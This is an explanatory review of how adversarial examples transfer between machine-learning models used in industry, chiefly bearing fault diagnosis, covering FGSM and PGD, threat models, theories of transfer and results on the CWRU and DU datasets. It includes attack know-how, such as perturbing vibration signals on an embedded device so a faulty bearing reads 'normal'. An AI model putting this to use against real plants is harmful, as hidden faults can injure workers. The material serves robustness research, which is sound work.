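# Transfer of adversarial attacks between industrial machine-learning systems

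## What is a transfer attack, and which industrial systems could it affect?

Many factories, power networks and chemical plants use machine-learning models to monitor their equipment. These models take sensor readings, camera images or network traffic and output a label or a number, such as the name of a bearing fault or the hours left before a pump fails. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. Some adversarial examples also cause errors in models other than the one used to build them. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example on their own model, then uses it against a different model whose internals they may never have seen.

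*Evaluating practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems via spectrogram-aware ensemble method* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker could hide a bearing fault. Sensors on a rotating machine record its vibration and pass the signal to a small embedded device, which sends it to a server. There a diagnosis model classifies the signal as "normal" or as one of several faults, and engineers act on the result. The server is strongly protected, but the embedded device is much less so. If a bearing is faulty, an attacker with access to the embedded device could add a small disturbance to the signal so that the model outputs "normal" and nobody inspects the bearing. This scenario is hypothetical and serves to frame laboratory experiments.

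### Basic terms

The altered vibration signal in that scenario is the adversarial example. If $x$ is the original signal (a list of readings) and $\delta$ is the disturbance, the adversarial example is $x' = x + \delta$. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one reading, so $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every reading $i$.

The meaning of a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, depends on how the data are scaled. *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses each signal's own minimum and maximum to scale it from −1 to 1, and sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, which is 5% of the signal's range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same change would be 0.05. Because each signal is scaled separately, the same $\varepsilon$ permits a larger physical change to a strong vibration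 than to a weak one.

The diagnosis model on the server is the target model. The attacker works out $\delta$ on a source model, or surrogate, which can be a public model or one the attacker has trained. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the target's internals, such as its structure and weights, and black-box if they don't. A transfer attack is a black-box attack on the target, but it includes a white-box attack on the source model, because the attacker knows everything about that model.

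An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output, while a targeted attack seeks a chosen one, such as "normal" for a faulty bearing. According to Lee and colleagues, an untargeted attack might make a healthy machine's signal look like some arbitrary fault and cause a needless shutdown, while a targeted attack that hides a fault can lead to a breakdown that injures people. Targeted attacks seem harder to transfer. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, cites a large image-recognition study in which untargeted examples transferred easily but targeted ones rarely produced the chosen label on the new model. The survey adds that the distinction disappears for a model with only two outputs, since only one wrong answer is possible. An untargeted attack is therefore enough to hide a fault from an alarm that reports only "normal" or "faulty".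 If the same kind of attack were used on a diagnosis model with several fault classes, the model could name the wrong fault, which would still bring an engineer to the machine.

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples fooling the source model that also fool the target model:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{examples that fool both source and target}}{\text{examples that fool the source}}$$

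If an attacker alters 200 signals, and 180 of them fool the source model and 45 of those 180 also fool the target, the transfer rate is 45/180, or 25%. In a targeted attack, an altered signal counts as transferring only if the target gives it the label the attacker chose. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, use essentially this measure. Industrial papers often use other measures. Kim and colleagues report how much accuracy the target loses, and Lee and colleagues mostly report the target's F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms into one number. Readers can't compare either figure directly with a transfer rate.

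### How an attacker computes the disturbance

Training a model means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. An attacker instead leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss, keeping the change within the budget. Two methods of doing this recur throughout the industrial literature.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With $g$ for the source model, $y$ for the true state of the machine and $L$ for the loss, it is

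$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(g(x), y)\big)$$

For each reading, the attacker determines whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise the loss, then shifts the reading by the whole budget in that direction.

FGSM takes a single step, so it can overshoot or miss if the loss changes direction along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the direction each time:

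$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(g(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any reading that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.02, a reading that starts at its original value and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after five steps and stays there. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random starting points and found that it consistently reached similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

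For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label and changes the input to lower the loss instead of raising it. Both targeted and untargeted attacks use the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which requires access to the model's weights. An attacker without access to the server cannot compute this gradient for the target model, so they need a source model.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

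*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes an attacker by their goal, knowledge and capability. Knowledge could include some of the training data, how the system turns raw inputs into features, the type of learning algorithm, the trained model itself, or the model's answers to chosen inputs. In the paper's "limited knowledge" scenario, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. The attacker collects a separate dataset, trains a surrogate model on it and attacks the surrogate.

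That is already a transfer attack, although it isn't called one. It assumes that the attacker's data come from the same underlying distribution as the target's. This is plausible for spam or malicious PDF files (their test case), because anyone can collect more of them. The assumption matters a great deal for industry, because data such as vibration readings from a particular compressor in a particular plant are much harder to collect.

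An attacker's capability in a plant depends largely on where they can alter the signal. Kim and colleagues assume the attacker can write to the embedded device. *CITADEL* (2026), which proposes a detector for radio jamming in industrial wireless networks, assumes a weaker attacker. This attacker can physically reach the sensors on the factory floor, but cannot tamper with their hardware, insert made-up readings, or break into the authenticated channel to the secured control room, where the main detection model runs. The threat model still includes transfer from a surrogate that the attacker trains on independently collected data. A success rate that researchers obtain by adding $\delta$ directly to a stored signal fits Kim and colleagues' assumptions far better than those in *CITADEL*.

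*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) distinguishes adversarial attacks from data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, and from model extraction, in which the attacker queries a model repeatedly to copy its function. Extraction can be the first stage of a transfer attack, since a good copy works well as the source model. The paper's term "cross-model attack" sounds similar to "transfer attack" but means an attack on the interaction between models within one system.

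### How researchers discovered transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one experiment, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in half and trained two small networks on the first half and one on the second. For each network, they looked for the smallest changes that would make it misread every test image, then tested the other two networks on the altered images.

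| Source and target trained on | Error at the smallest disturbance | Error after enlarging it |
|---|---|---|
| The same half of the data | 6.25% and 26.2% | 96% and 98% |
| Different halves | 5.1% to 8.2% | 22% to 50% |
| Random noise of similar size, for comparison | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The enlargement raised the typical change per pixel from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Transfer between the two halves was weak at the smaller size and substantial at the larger one, though still well below the transfer between the two networks with shared training data. Any transfer was surprising at the time, because one might have expected each network's weak spots to be accidents of its own training.

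*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) used transfer to attack a model when the attacker can only submit inputs and read the labels that come back. The attacker submits a handful of inputs to the target and trains a substitute model on the labels it returns. They then generate new inputs in the directions in which the substitute's output changes most, get labels for these from the target and retrain the substitute. After a few rounds, they run an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and send the resulting adversarial examples to the target. A neural network hosted by MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of them. With simpler substitutes, the same approach reached 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow put the number of queries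 in the Amazon and Google attacks at 800.

These high rates depend on being able to query the target. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, explains that an attacker who trains on their own data relies partly on luck, while one who can imitate the target's answers can improve their odds with effort. If a diagnosis model reports only to a screen in the maintenance office, an outsider has no answers to imitate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that someone might query an industrial model through its connected devices, so whether the attacker gets feedback depends on the installation.

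### Industrial models and the cost of a wrong output

Fault diagnosis models use sensor signals to identify the state or fault of a machine or process. A wrong diagnosis can lead to a breakdown if it misses a fault, or to an unnecessary shutdown if it raises a false alarm. Most of the research is on bearings, partly because they are so widely used and partly because public data exist. Some work looks at other equipment. *Exposing Vulnerabilities* (Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues, 2025), for example, studies physical attacks on industrial air-cooling systems.

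In a chemical process, a diagnosis model reads many temperatures, pressures and flows at once, and a wrong diagnosis may send operators to the wrong valve while the real disturbance grows. A model that locates faults on a power network could mislead operators in a similar way. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists what an attacker might want from such a model: suppressed alarms, a fault reported in the wrong place, unsafe decisions by operators and instability that nobody notices. The paper studies a backdoor, a hidden flaw that the attacker plants during training, so it provides no evidence about adversarial examples, but the consequences of a wrong output would be much the same.

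Remaining-life models estimate how long a component can run before it fails. The component may fail in service if the estimate is too long, while an estimate that is too short makes the plant throw away good parts and stop more often than necessary. Soft sensors use readings that are easy to get to estimate a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure directly, such as the composition of a product. An error in that estimate can spoil a batch. If an automatic controller uses the estimate, it will also correct a deviation that doesn't exist.

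Both of these output a number, whereas a diagnosis model outputs a class, so a successful attack is harder to define. Almost any disturbance slightly changes a predicted life of 400 hours. Before anyone can state a transfer rate, they have to decide how large an error counts as a successful attack, and they should base that choice on the maintenance decision that depends on the prediction.

Visual inspection models look for defects in images of products. If a model misses a defect, the faulty product goes on to the customer or the next stage of assembly, and if it reports a defect that isn't there, a good part is scrapped. Among industrial models, these are the most similar to the image classifiers on which researchers first studied transfer.

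Unlike the other systems, anomaly and intrusion detectors often exist to catch attackers. Their designers therefore have to plan for deliberate evasion as a normal event, whereas most designers of bearing diagnosis models have planned for noise and wear. In *CITADEL*, for example, the attacker wants the detector to label jammed radio measurements as benign so that the jamming can continue without an alarm.

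### The main test data

The Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) bearing set is the most common benchmark. It contains vibration recordings from a test rig at four motor loads, from 0 to 3 horsepower, with faults on the inner race, the outer race or the rolling elements, in diameters of 0.007, 0.014 and 0.021 inches. Papers divide these recordings into classes differently. Lee and colleagues ignore the fault diameter and classify signals into four states, while *RES-HD* (2022), a study of a more attack-resistant diagnosis method, uses ten classes, with a separate one for each combination of fault location and diameter. Only the ten-class version counts a wrong diameter as an error. The set is also easy to classify, and *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) notes that several standard networks exceed 99% accuracy on it, but that accuracy was measured on unaltered signals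 and doesn't show how well the networks would handle altered ones.

Lee and colleagues recorded the Dongguk University (DU) dataset on their own rig in Seoul. The rig has three bearings, so the signal from one contains noise from its neighbours, as it would in a real machine. They ran it at 900 revolutions per minute under a load of 200 kilograms-force and took 10,000 readings a second, compared with 48,000 a second in the part of CWRU that they used. They cut both datasets into stretches of 2,048 readings, so one input covers about 43 milliseconds of the CWRU machine's operation and about 205 milliseconds of the DU machine's, which gives some idea of how much two bearing-diagnosis datasets can differ.

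The usual benchmark for chemical processes is the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer simulation that James Downs and Ernest Vogel of Eastman Chemical published in 1993. It models a plant with a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper, with 41 measured variables and 20 preset disturbances. Researchers can generate as much data from it as they like, but they can't use it to learn how a disturbance would behave in real instruments and wiring.

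### Three distances an attack may have to cross

The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* classifies transfer by whether the source and target differ in model, learning technique or task. This scheme suits image recognition, where everyone can download the same images. In industry, the attacker's data may differ from the plant's as much as the models do, so it makes more sense to distinguish transfer to another model, to another machine or plant, and to another task.

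In a transfer to another model, the attacker has data from the right machine but doesn't know which network the plant has trained on it. Lee and colleagues tested this case in their bearing experiments, where they transferred attacks among six network designs and used the same dataset for source and target.

Transferring an attack to another machine or plant is harder to arrange and probably harder to do. The attacker might train a model on a public dataset, or on data from a similar pump in their own workshop, and then attack a machine with different bearings, speeds, loads and sensors. The early experiments on "different training sets" do not show whether this would work, because they took those sets from a single collection of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues divided it into halves, and Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow divided it into fifths.

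An attack crosses to another task if, for example, the attacker builds the disturbance on a fault diagnosis model and uses it against a model that predicts remaining life. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow claim only that attacks transfer between models that perform the same task. Transfer between tasks is more likely when both models reuse the same pretrained backbone, the general part of a network that a supplier trains once for many later models, because the two may then share most of their weights.

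An outsider with no data from the plant would have to cross the first two distances at once, so an engineer can infer very little about that outsider's chances of success from a high transfer rate between two networks trained on the same CWRU recordings.

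## Why would an input that fools one model fool another?

An attacker who runs FGSM or PGD on a source model follows that model's gradient. The target model has different weights and therefore a different gradient, so the same disturbance may not raise its loss. Whether it does depends mostly on how similar the two gradients are.

### The rise in the target's loss

Let $L_t(x)$ be the target's loss on a signal $x$, and $g_t = \nabla_x L_t(x)$ its gradient. The gradient has one entry per reading, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that reading increases. For a small disturbance $\delta$, the effects of the separate readings add up:

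$$L_t(x+\delta) - L_t(x) \approx \delta \cdot g_t = \sum_i \delta_i\, g_{t,i}$$

This is a first-order approximation, because it treats the gradient as constant over the distance that the input moves. The attacker doesn't know $g_t$ and uses the source's gradient, $g_s$, instead. With FGSM, $\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})$, so

$$\text{rise} \approx \varepsilon \Big( \sum_{\text{signs agree}} |g_{t,i}| \;-\; \sum_{\text{signs differ}} |g_{t,i}| \Big)$$

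The attack's change to a reading raises the target's loss if the two gradients have the same sign for that reading, and lowers it if the signs differ. The readings to which the target is most sensitive have the largest effect.

The formula is simpler if the budget limits the overall size of the disturbance (the square root of the sum of its squares) instead of the change to each reading. The attacker's best move is then to go straight along $g_s$, which gives

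$$\text{rise} \approx \varepsilon \, \lVert g_t \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would achieve $\varepsilon \lVert g_t \rVert$, so $\cos\theta$ is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. It is also a natural measure of gradient alignment. At 1 the attack loses nothing, at 0 it has no first-order effect, and below 0 it makes the target more confident of the right answer.

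In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) also linearise the loss and arrive at these two factors, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's. They add a third, how much the source's loss varies between training sets. If that loss is very irregular, the attack may settle on a peak that exists only in the source model. Their experiments on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware supported the analysis, and source models with gradients better aligned with the target's produced more successful attacks.

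A transfer can therefore fail because the target is insensitive (a small $\lVert g_t \rVert$) or because the attack points the wrong way (a small $\cos\theta$). Only the first is reassuring, because an attack made with a different source model might point the right way. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) similarly argues that a low success rate against detectors of faked images may reflect a badly matched pair of models rather than a robust target.

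### A worked example

Suppose two linear models take the same 100 numbers as input. Each model multiplies every number by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds the results and a constant, and gives the right answer if the total is above zero. On the unaltered input, both models score 0.5, which is their decision margin. The attacker can change each number by at most 0.1.

The gradient of a linear model's score is its list of weights. To lower the source's score, FGSM moves each input by 0.1 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and all 100 together lower it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, which makes the source's answer wrong.

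The same disturbance lowers the target's score by 0.01 for each weight whose sign matches the source's and raises it by 0.01 for each weight whose sign differs. With 80 matches and 20 mismatches, the score falls by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

| Weight signs that agree | Fall in the target's score | Target's new score | Is the target fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | −0.5 | Yes |
| 80% | 0.6 | −0.1 | Yes |
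| 70% | 0.4 | 0.1 | No |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | No |

The attack starts to transfer between two models when 75 of their 100 weights have the same sign. Models with unrelated weights would agree on about 50 signs, give or take 5, and would reach 75 by luck less than one time in a million. Frequent transfer between models of this kind would mean that training had pushed their weights in the same direction.

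Random noise does far less damage than a transferred attack. If each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel, and either model's score typically changes by about 0.1 (one standard deviation). Noise would cause an error only if it changed the score by five standard deviations, which is very unlikely. A model can therefore handle sensor noise very well and still fail against a deliberate disturbance of the same size.

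The result is also sensitive to the budget. At 70% agreement, a budget of 0.1 does not fool the target, but any budget above 0.125 would. Similarly, Szegedy and colleagues found that transfer on handwritten digits rose steeply when they enlarged their disturbances. A transfer rate measured at one budget is therefore a poor guide to the rate at a slightly larger one.

### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear models in this example. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, FGSM changes its score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows in proportion to $n$ even though no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The change caused by random noise grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so FGSM is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective.

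That ratio is 10 for the 100 inputs above, about 45 for the windows of 2,048 vibration readings that Lee and colleagues used, and only about 6 for a single snapshot of the 41 measured variables in the Tennessee Eastman process. With the weights, budget and margin of the worked example but only 41 inputs, FGSM would lower the source's score by 0.41, which is too little to fool even the source. The linear account therefore predicts that small disturbances are more dangerous to a model that takes long stretches of vibration as input than to one that takes a single process snapshot. A process model that takes many past snapshots at once loses this advantage.

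Having many input features explains why adversarial examples exist, but transfer also requires different models to have similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. This classifier's weights stay roughly the same when it is trained on different samples of that data, because a method that generalises well should produce similar results from similar data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates this with two logistic regressions, a basic kind of linear classifier, whose weights look much alike after training on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

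To test whether linear behaviour explains these shared mistakes, Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to two shallow models, one linear and one nonlinear, which responds only to inputs close to stored patterns. When the deep network and the linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and the nonlinear model were both wrong, they did so 54.3% of the time. Linear behaviour seems to account for a good part of the agreement, but the nonlinear model also agreed often, and the researchers accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

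Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the premise more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. If the strict version of the linear account were true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every region on the line between the two and found that it crossed many. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as a random direction. The gradients along the line also differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, which counts against the claim that too much linearity causes the vulnerability.

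These results undermine the assumption of a constant gradient, but an exact version of the formula doesn't need it:

$$L_t(x+\delta) - L_t(x) = \int_0^1 \delta \cdot \nabla_x L_t(x + s\,\delta)\, ds$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 at the original input to 1 at the altered one. Transfer depends on how well the disturbance lines up with the target's gradient on average along that path, and the gradient at the starting point is only a rough guide. Different attacks take different paths, so alignment isn't a fixed property of two models. The deepfake study's results fit this. One attack's success depended more on whether the two detectors shared a backbone, while another's depended more on their pretraining and training data. However, the researchers didn't measure gradients, so they couldn't confirm the cause.

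The common linear classifier explanation fits some industrial data better than others. In process data, a fault often shifts the average of several variables, which a linear model can detect. But software usually cuts raw vibration recordings into windows that start at arbitrary points in the shaft's rotation. The knock from a damaged bearing therefore appears at a different place in each window and largely cancels out in the average, leaving little for a linear classifier to learn. It could learn more from a spectrum, where the fault increases the amplitude at the same frequencies wherever the window starts. If attacks transfer between networks that take raw vibration as input, a shared set of linear weights is probably not the main reason. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear explanation on images, as did Sotoudeh and Thakur.

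### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

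It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst change that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. It helps the model on ordinary inputs, but a small disturbance can reverse it. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use such features whenever they help. Two networks trained on samples from the same source are likely to learn many of the same features, and an attack that reverses those will fool both.

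The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial disturbances contain real information about the classes. The researchers slightly altered a photograph of, say, a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. After doing this to a whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

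| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence, because the new network could do well on real photographs only by learning from the small disturbances. If every altered dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and score badly. In the random-label version, by contrast, a little of the accuracy could come from traces of robust features that the alteration introduced.

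To link this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label images, which they had built with a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. Five designs is a small sample, and some other similarity to ResNet-50 could produce the same pattern. In supporting work that they cite, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial disturbances that don't transfer and found that a network couldn't learn a good classifier from them. His result also shows, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, that some adversarial examples don't come from useful features.

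In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness in models that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They regard these features as shortcuts that suit one style of training. If so, an attack built on a labelled fault classifier might transfer poorly to an anomaly detector that has learned only what normal operation looks like. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues measured how useful the features were, not whether attacks transferred.

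*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers a more recent explanation, based on how networks store what they learn. A network often represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts can't all be perpendicular, and strengthening one concept slightly disturbs others. An attacker can combine many of these side effects into a large error. In synthetic settings where the researchers controlled how much the directions overlapped, overlap alone was enough to create the vulnerability. Models trained on similar data also developed similar patterns of interference, which would make attacks transfer even if the disturbances contained no useful features.

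Both accounts predict that attacks on industrial data will transfer well between models trained on the same recordings. A bearing dataset might contain a faint electrical hum or a resonance in the test rig's frame that happens to differ between the healthy and the faulty recordings. Every network trained on that dataset could learn to use it. A network trained on data from another machine would not learn the same pattern, so an attack that exploited it would fail there. Attacks on faint patterns caused by the fault itself would be more likely to transfer between similar machines. Ilyas and colleagues worked with photographs, but an engineer could easily repeat their relabelling experiment on vibration windows. A score well above chance on unaltered signals would be evidence that the plant's own data contain predictive but fragile features.

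### Shared adversarial directions

Two models need not have the same gradient for an attack to transfer, because a vulnerable model usually has many directions in which a small change will fool it. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, worked out how many. Suppose that fooling a model takes only a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest effect that the budget allows. To first order, the number of mutually perpendicular directions that achieve this is at most

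$$k = \min\big(\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor,\; n\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. In the worked example, the greatest possible fall in the score was 1.0 and the margin was 0.5, so $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there are four such directions. (This treats the budget as a limit on overall size.) An attacker who could lower the score by five times the margin would have 25. The more directions each model has, the more likely it is that the two sets overlap.

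Tramèr and colleagues measured the overlap on handwritten digits. For two networks without convolutional layers, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source, of which about 25 also fooled the target. Random disturbances from the space these directions span fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, which scan the input with small filters, they found only 15 directions, of which about 2 transferred. Many fault diagnosis networks are convolutional, so the smaller numbers probably apply better to them. The attacks were also allowed large disturbances, with an overall size of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 if spread evenly over the image.

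They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a model's answer changes. An image moving in the adversarial direction crossed the source network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 away from that point. When the target had been through adversarial training (training on attacked inputs), the gap was still only 0.63. A disturbance of size 5 goes well past both boundaries. Demontis and colleagues push their examples as far past the source's boundary as the budget allows, because an attack that stops as soon as the source is wrong may leave the input on the correct side of the target's boundary.

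One of their attacks used no source model at all. They computed the average 3 and the average 7 and shifted each image along the difference between them, towards the other digit. The correct digits remained obvious to a person, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a plain neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The same method worked on models that separate Android malware from harmless apps. Changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features reduced accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. The evidence for shared directions therefore extends beyond images, unlike the evidence for fragile features.

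The attack works only where the class averages differ in a way that the models use. This is likely in process data, where a stuck valve may move several temperatures and flows away from normal. It is unlikely in raw vibration data, where the averages are close to zero for both healthy and faulty bearings.

### Accurate, vulnerable models that don't share attacks

Attacks do not always transfer between two models, even when both are accurate and vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues built a dataset that shows this. They first trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. More than 60% of attacks transferred. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s.

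The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, and the quadratic model used it. The linear model couldn't, because each pixel on its own was as likely to be positive in a 3 as in a 7. Both models remained easy to fool, the linear one with an ordinary gradient attack and the quadratic one by flipping the sign of the central pixels. Neither attack transferred, and fooling both models required both changes at once.

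Process data could have the same structure. Suppose a flow and a pressure normally rise and fall together, and a fault makes them move in opposite directions without changing the average of either. A model that processes each variable separately would not detect this change and would rely on other features, while a model that compares the variables would rely heavily on it. Attacks would then transfer poorly between the two models, at least for that fault.

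Tramèr and colleagues also point out that an attack aimed at one model can't affect another that reads entirely different inputs. A diagnosis model that reads vibration and another that reads motor current nearly meet this condition, provided the attacker can't alter both signals. An attack built on a third model that reads both signals could still fool both models.

Recent work suggests that ordinarily trained models may be less similar in what they are sensitive to than early experiments implied. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to. Ordinarily trained classifiers showed almost no similarity, and a plain PGD attack transferred weakly between them. Adversarially trained classifiers were consistently similar to one another, and attacks transferred better between them. *Defense That Attacks*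 (2025) found that ordinarily trained image networks tended to rely on small, localised parts of an image, and that attacks built on them were specific to the source network. Attacks built on adversarially trained networks transferred more widely. Even after ordinary training, however, attacks transferred easily between closely related designs, such as a smaller and a larger version of the same network.

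One possible reason for the difference is that handwritten digits are easy to classify. A linear model can separate 3s from 7s with 98% accuracy, so most models may use much the same patterns. Harder problems could allow models to succeed in more varied ways. The CWRU bearing data are also easy to classify, so transfer rates measured on them may not hold for a plant where faults are harder to tell apart.

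### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, asked why attacks on a model's input often transfer when attacks on its internal representation usually don't. An internal representation is the list of numbers that a network computes partway through, before it produces an answer. Write the source as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the representation and $w$ holds the weights of the last step. Now take a second network that has the same representation, transformed by an invertible matrix $Q$, and whose last step undoes the transformation:

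$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top} w, \qquad \tilde{w}\cdot\tilde{\phi}(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any attack on the input transfers perfectly. But if an attacker adds a disturbance $r$ directly to the representation, the source's output changes by $w \cdot r$ and the target's by $w \cdot Qr$, which can differ. When $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the strongest attack on the source has an average effect of zero on the target and is as likely to help it as to harm it. The effect is typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$ as large as on the source, or around 4% with 512 dimensions.

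Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on the input were about as successful on the other networks as on the source network, or slightly less so. Attacks on the internal layers worked on the source network but mostly failed on the others, with occasional success at the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least. They note that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the proof describes an ideal case. The experiment is also about the easiest possible test of input transfer, because the ten networks were nearly identical.

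Language models fine-tuned from the same original were an exception. Their representations were still closely aligned, and attacks transferred between them. Industrial models that share a pretrained backbone may resemble one another in the same way.

Someone who tampers with a sensor signal is attacking the input, so the failure of representation attacks does little to protect a plant. However, Gupta and colleagues' argument depends on both models reading the same input in the same form, and industrial models often don't. For instance, Lee and colleagues' two bearing datasets have 48,000 and 10,000 readings a second. A disturbance that repeats every 24 readings is a 2,000 Hz vibration in the first and about a 417 Hz vibration in the second. If an attacker copied the disturbance reading by reading, the target model would receive a physically different signal from the one that fooled the source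 model.

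## How well do attacks transfer between models trained on the same machine's data?

The effect on the target model ranges from misdiagnosing every signal to almost no change. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on bearings. In these experiments, researchers change the network but keep the machine, sensor and recordings the same, so the attack only has to transfer to another model.

### Six networks and two bearing rigs

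Lee and colleagues trained six network designs on the CWRU recordings and again on their own DU recordings. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network without convolutional layers. CNN1D, the temporal convolutional network (TCN) and WDCNN are convolutional, and WDCNN has unusually wide filters in its first layer to cope with noisy vibration. LSTM-FCN and GRU-FCN each combine a convolutional branch with a recurrent branch, which reads the signal in order and keeps a memory of earlier parts. These two networks differ mainly in the type of memory unit.

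The researchers used each network in turn to generate attacks on the other five, giving 30 pairs per dataset. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Besides FGSM and PGD, they tried two attacks from image recognition: DIM, which randomly transforms the input at each step, and TIM, which smooths the gradient. They compared all four with their own frequency-based attack, FITA.

They ran every attack in two scenarios, untargeted (which they call "random") and targeted.

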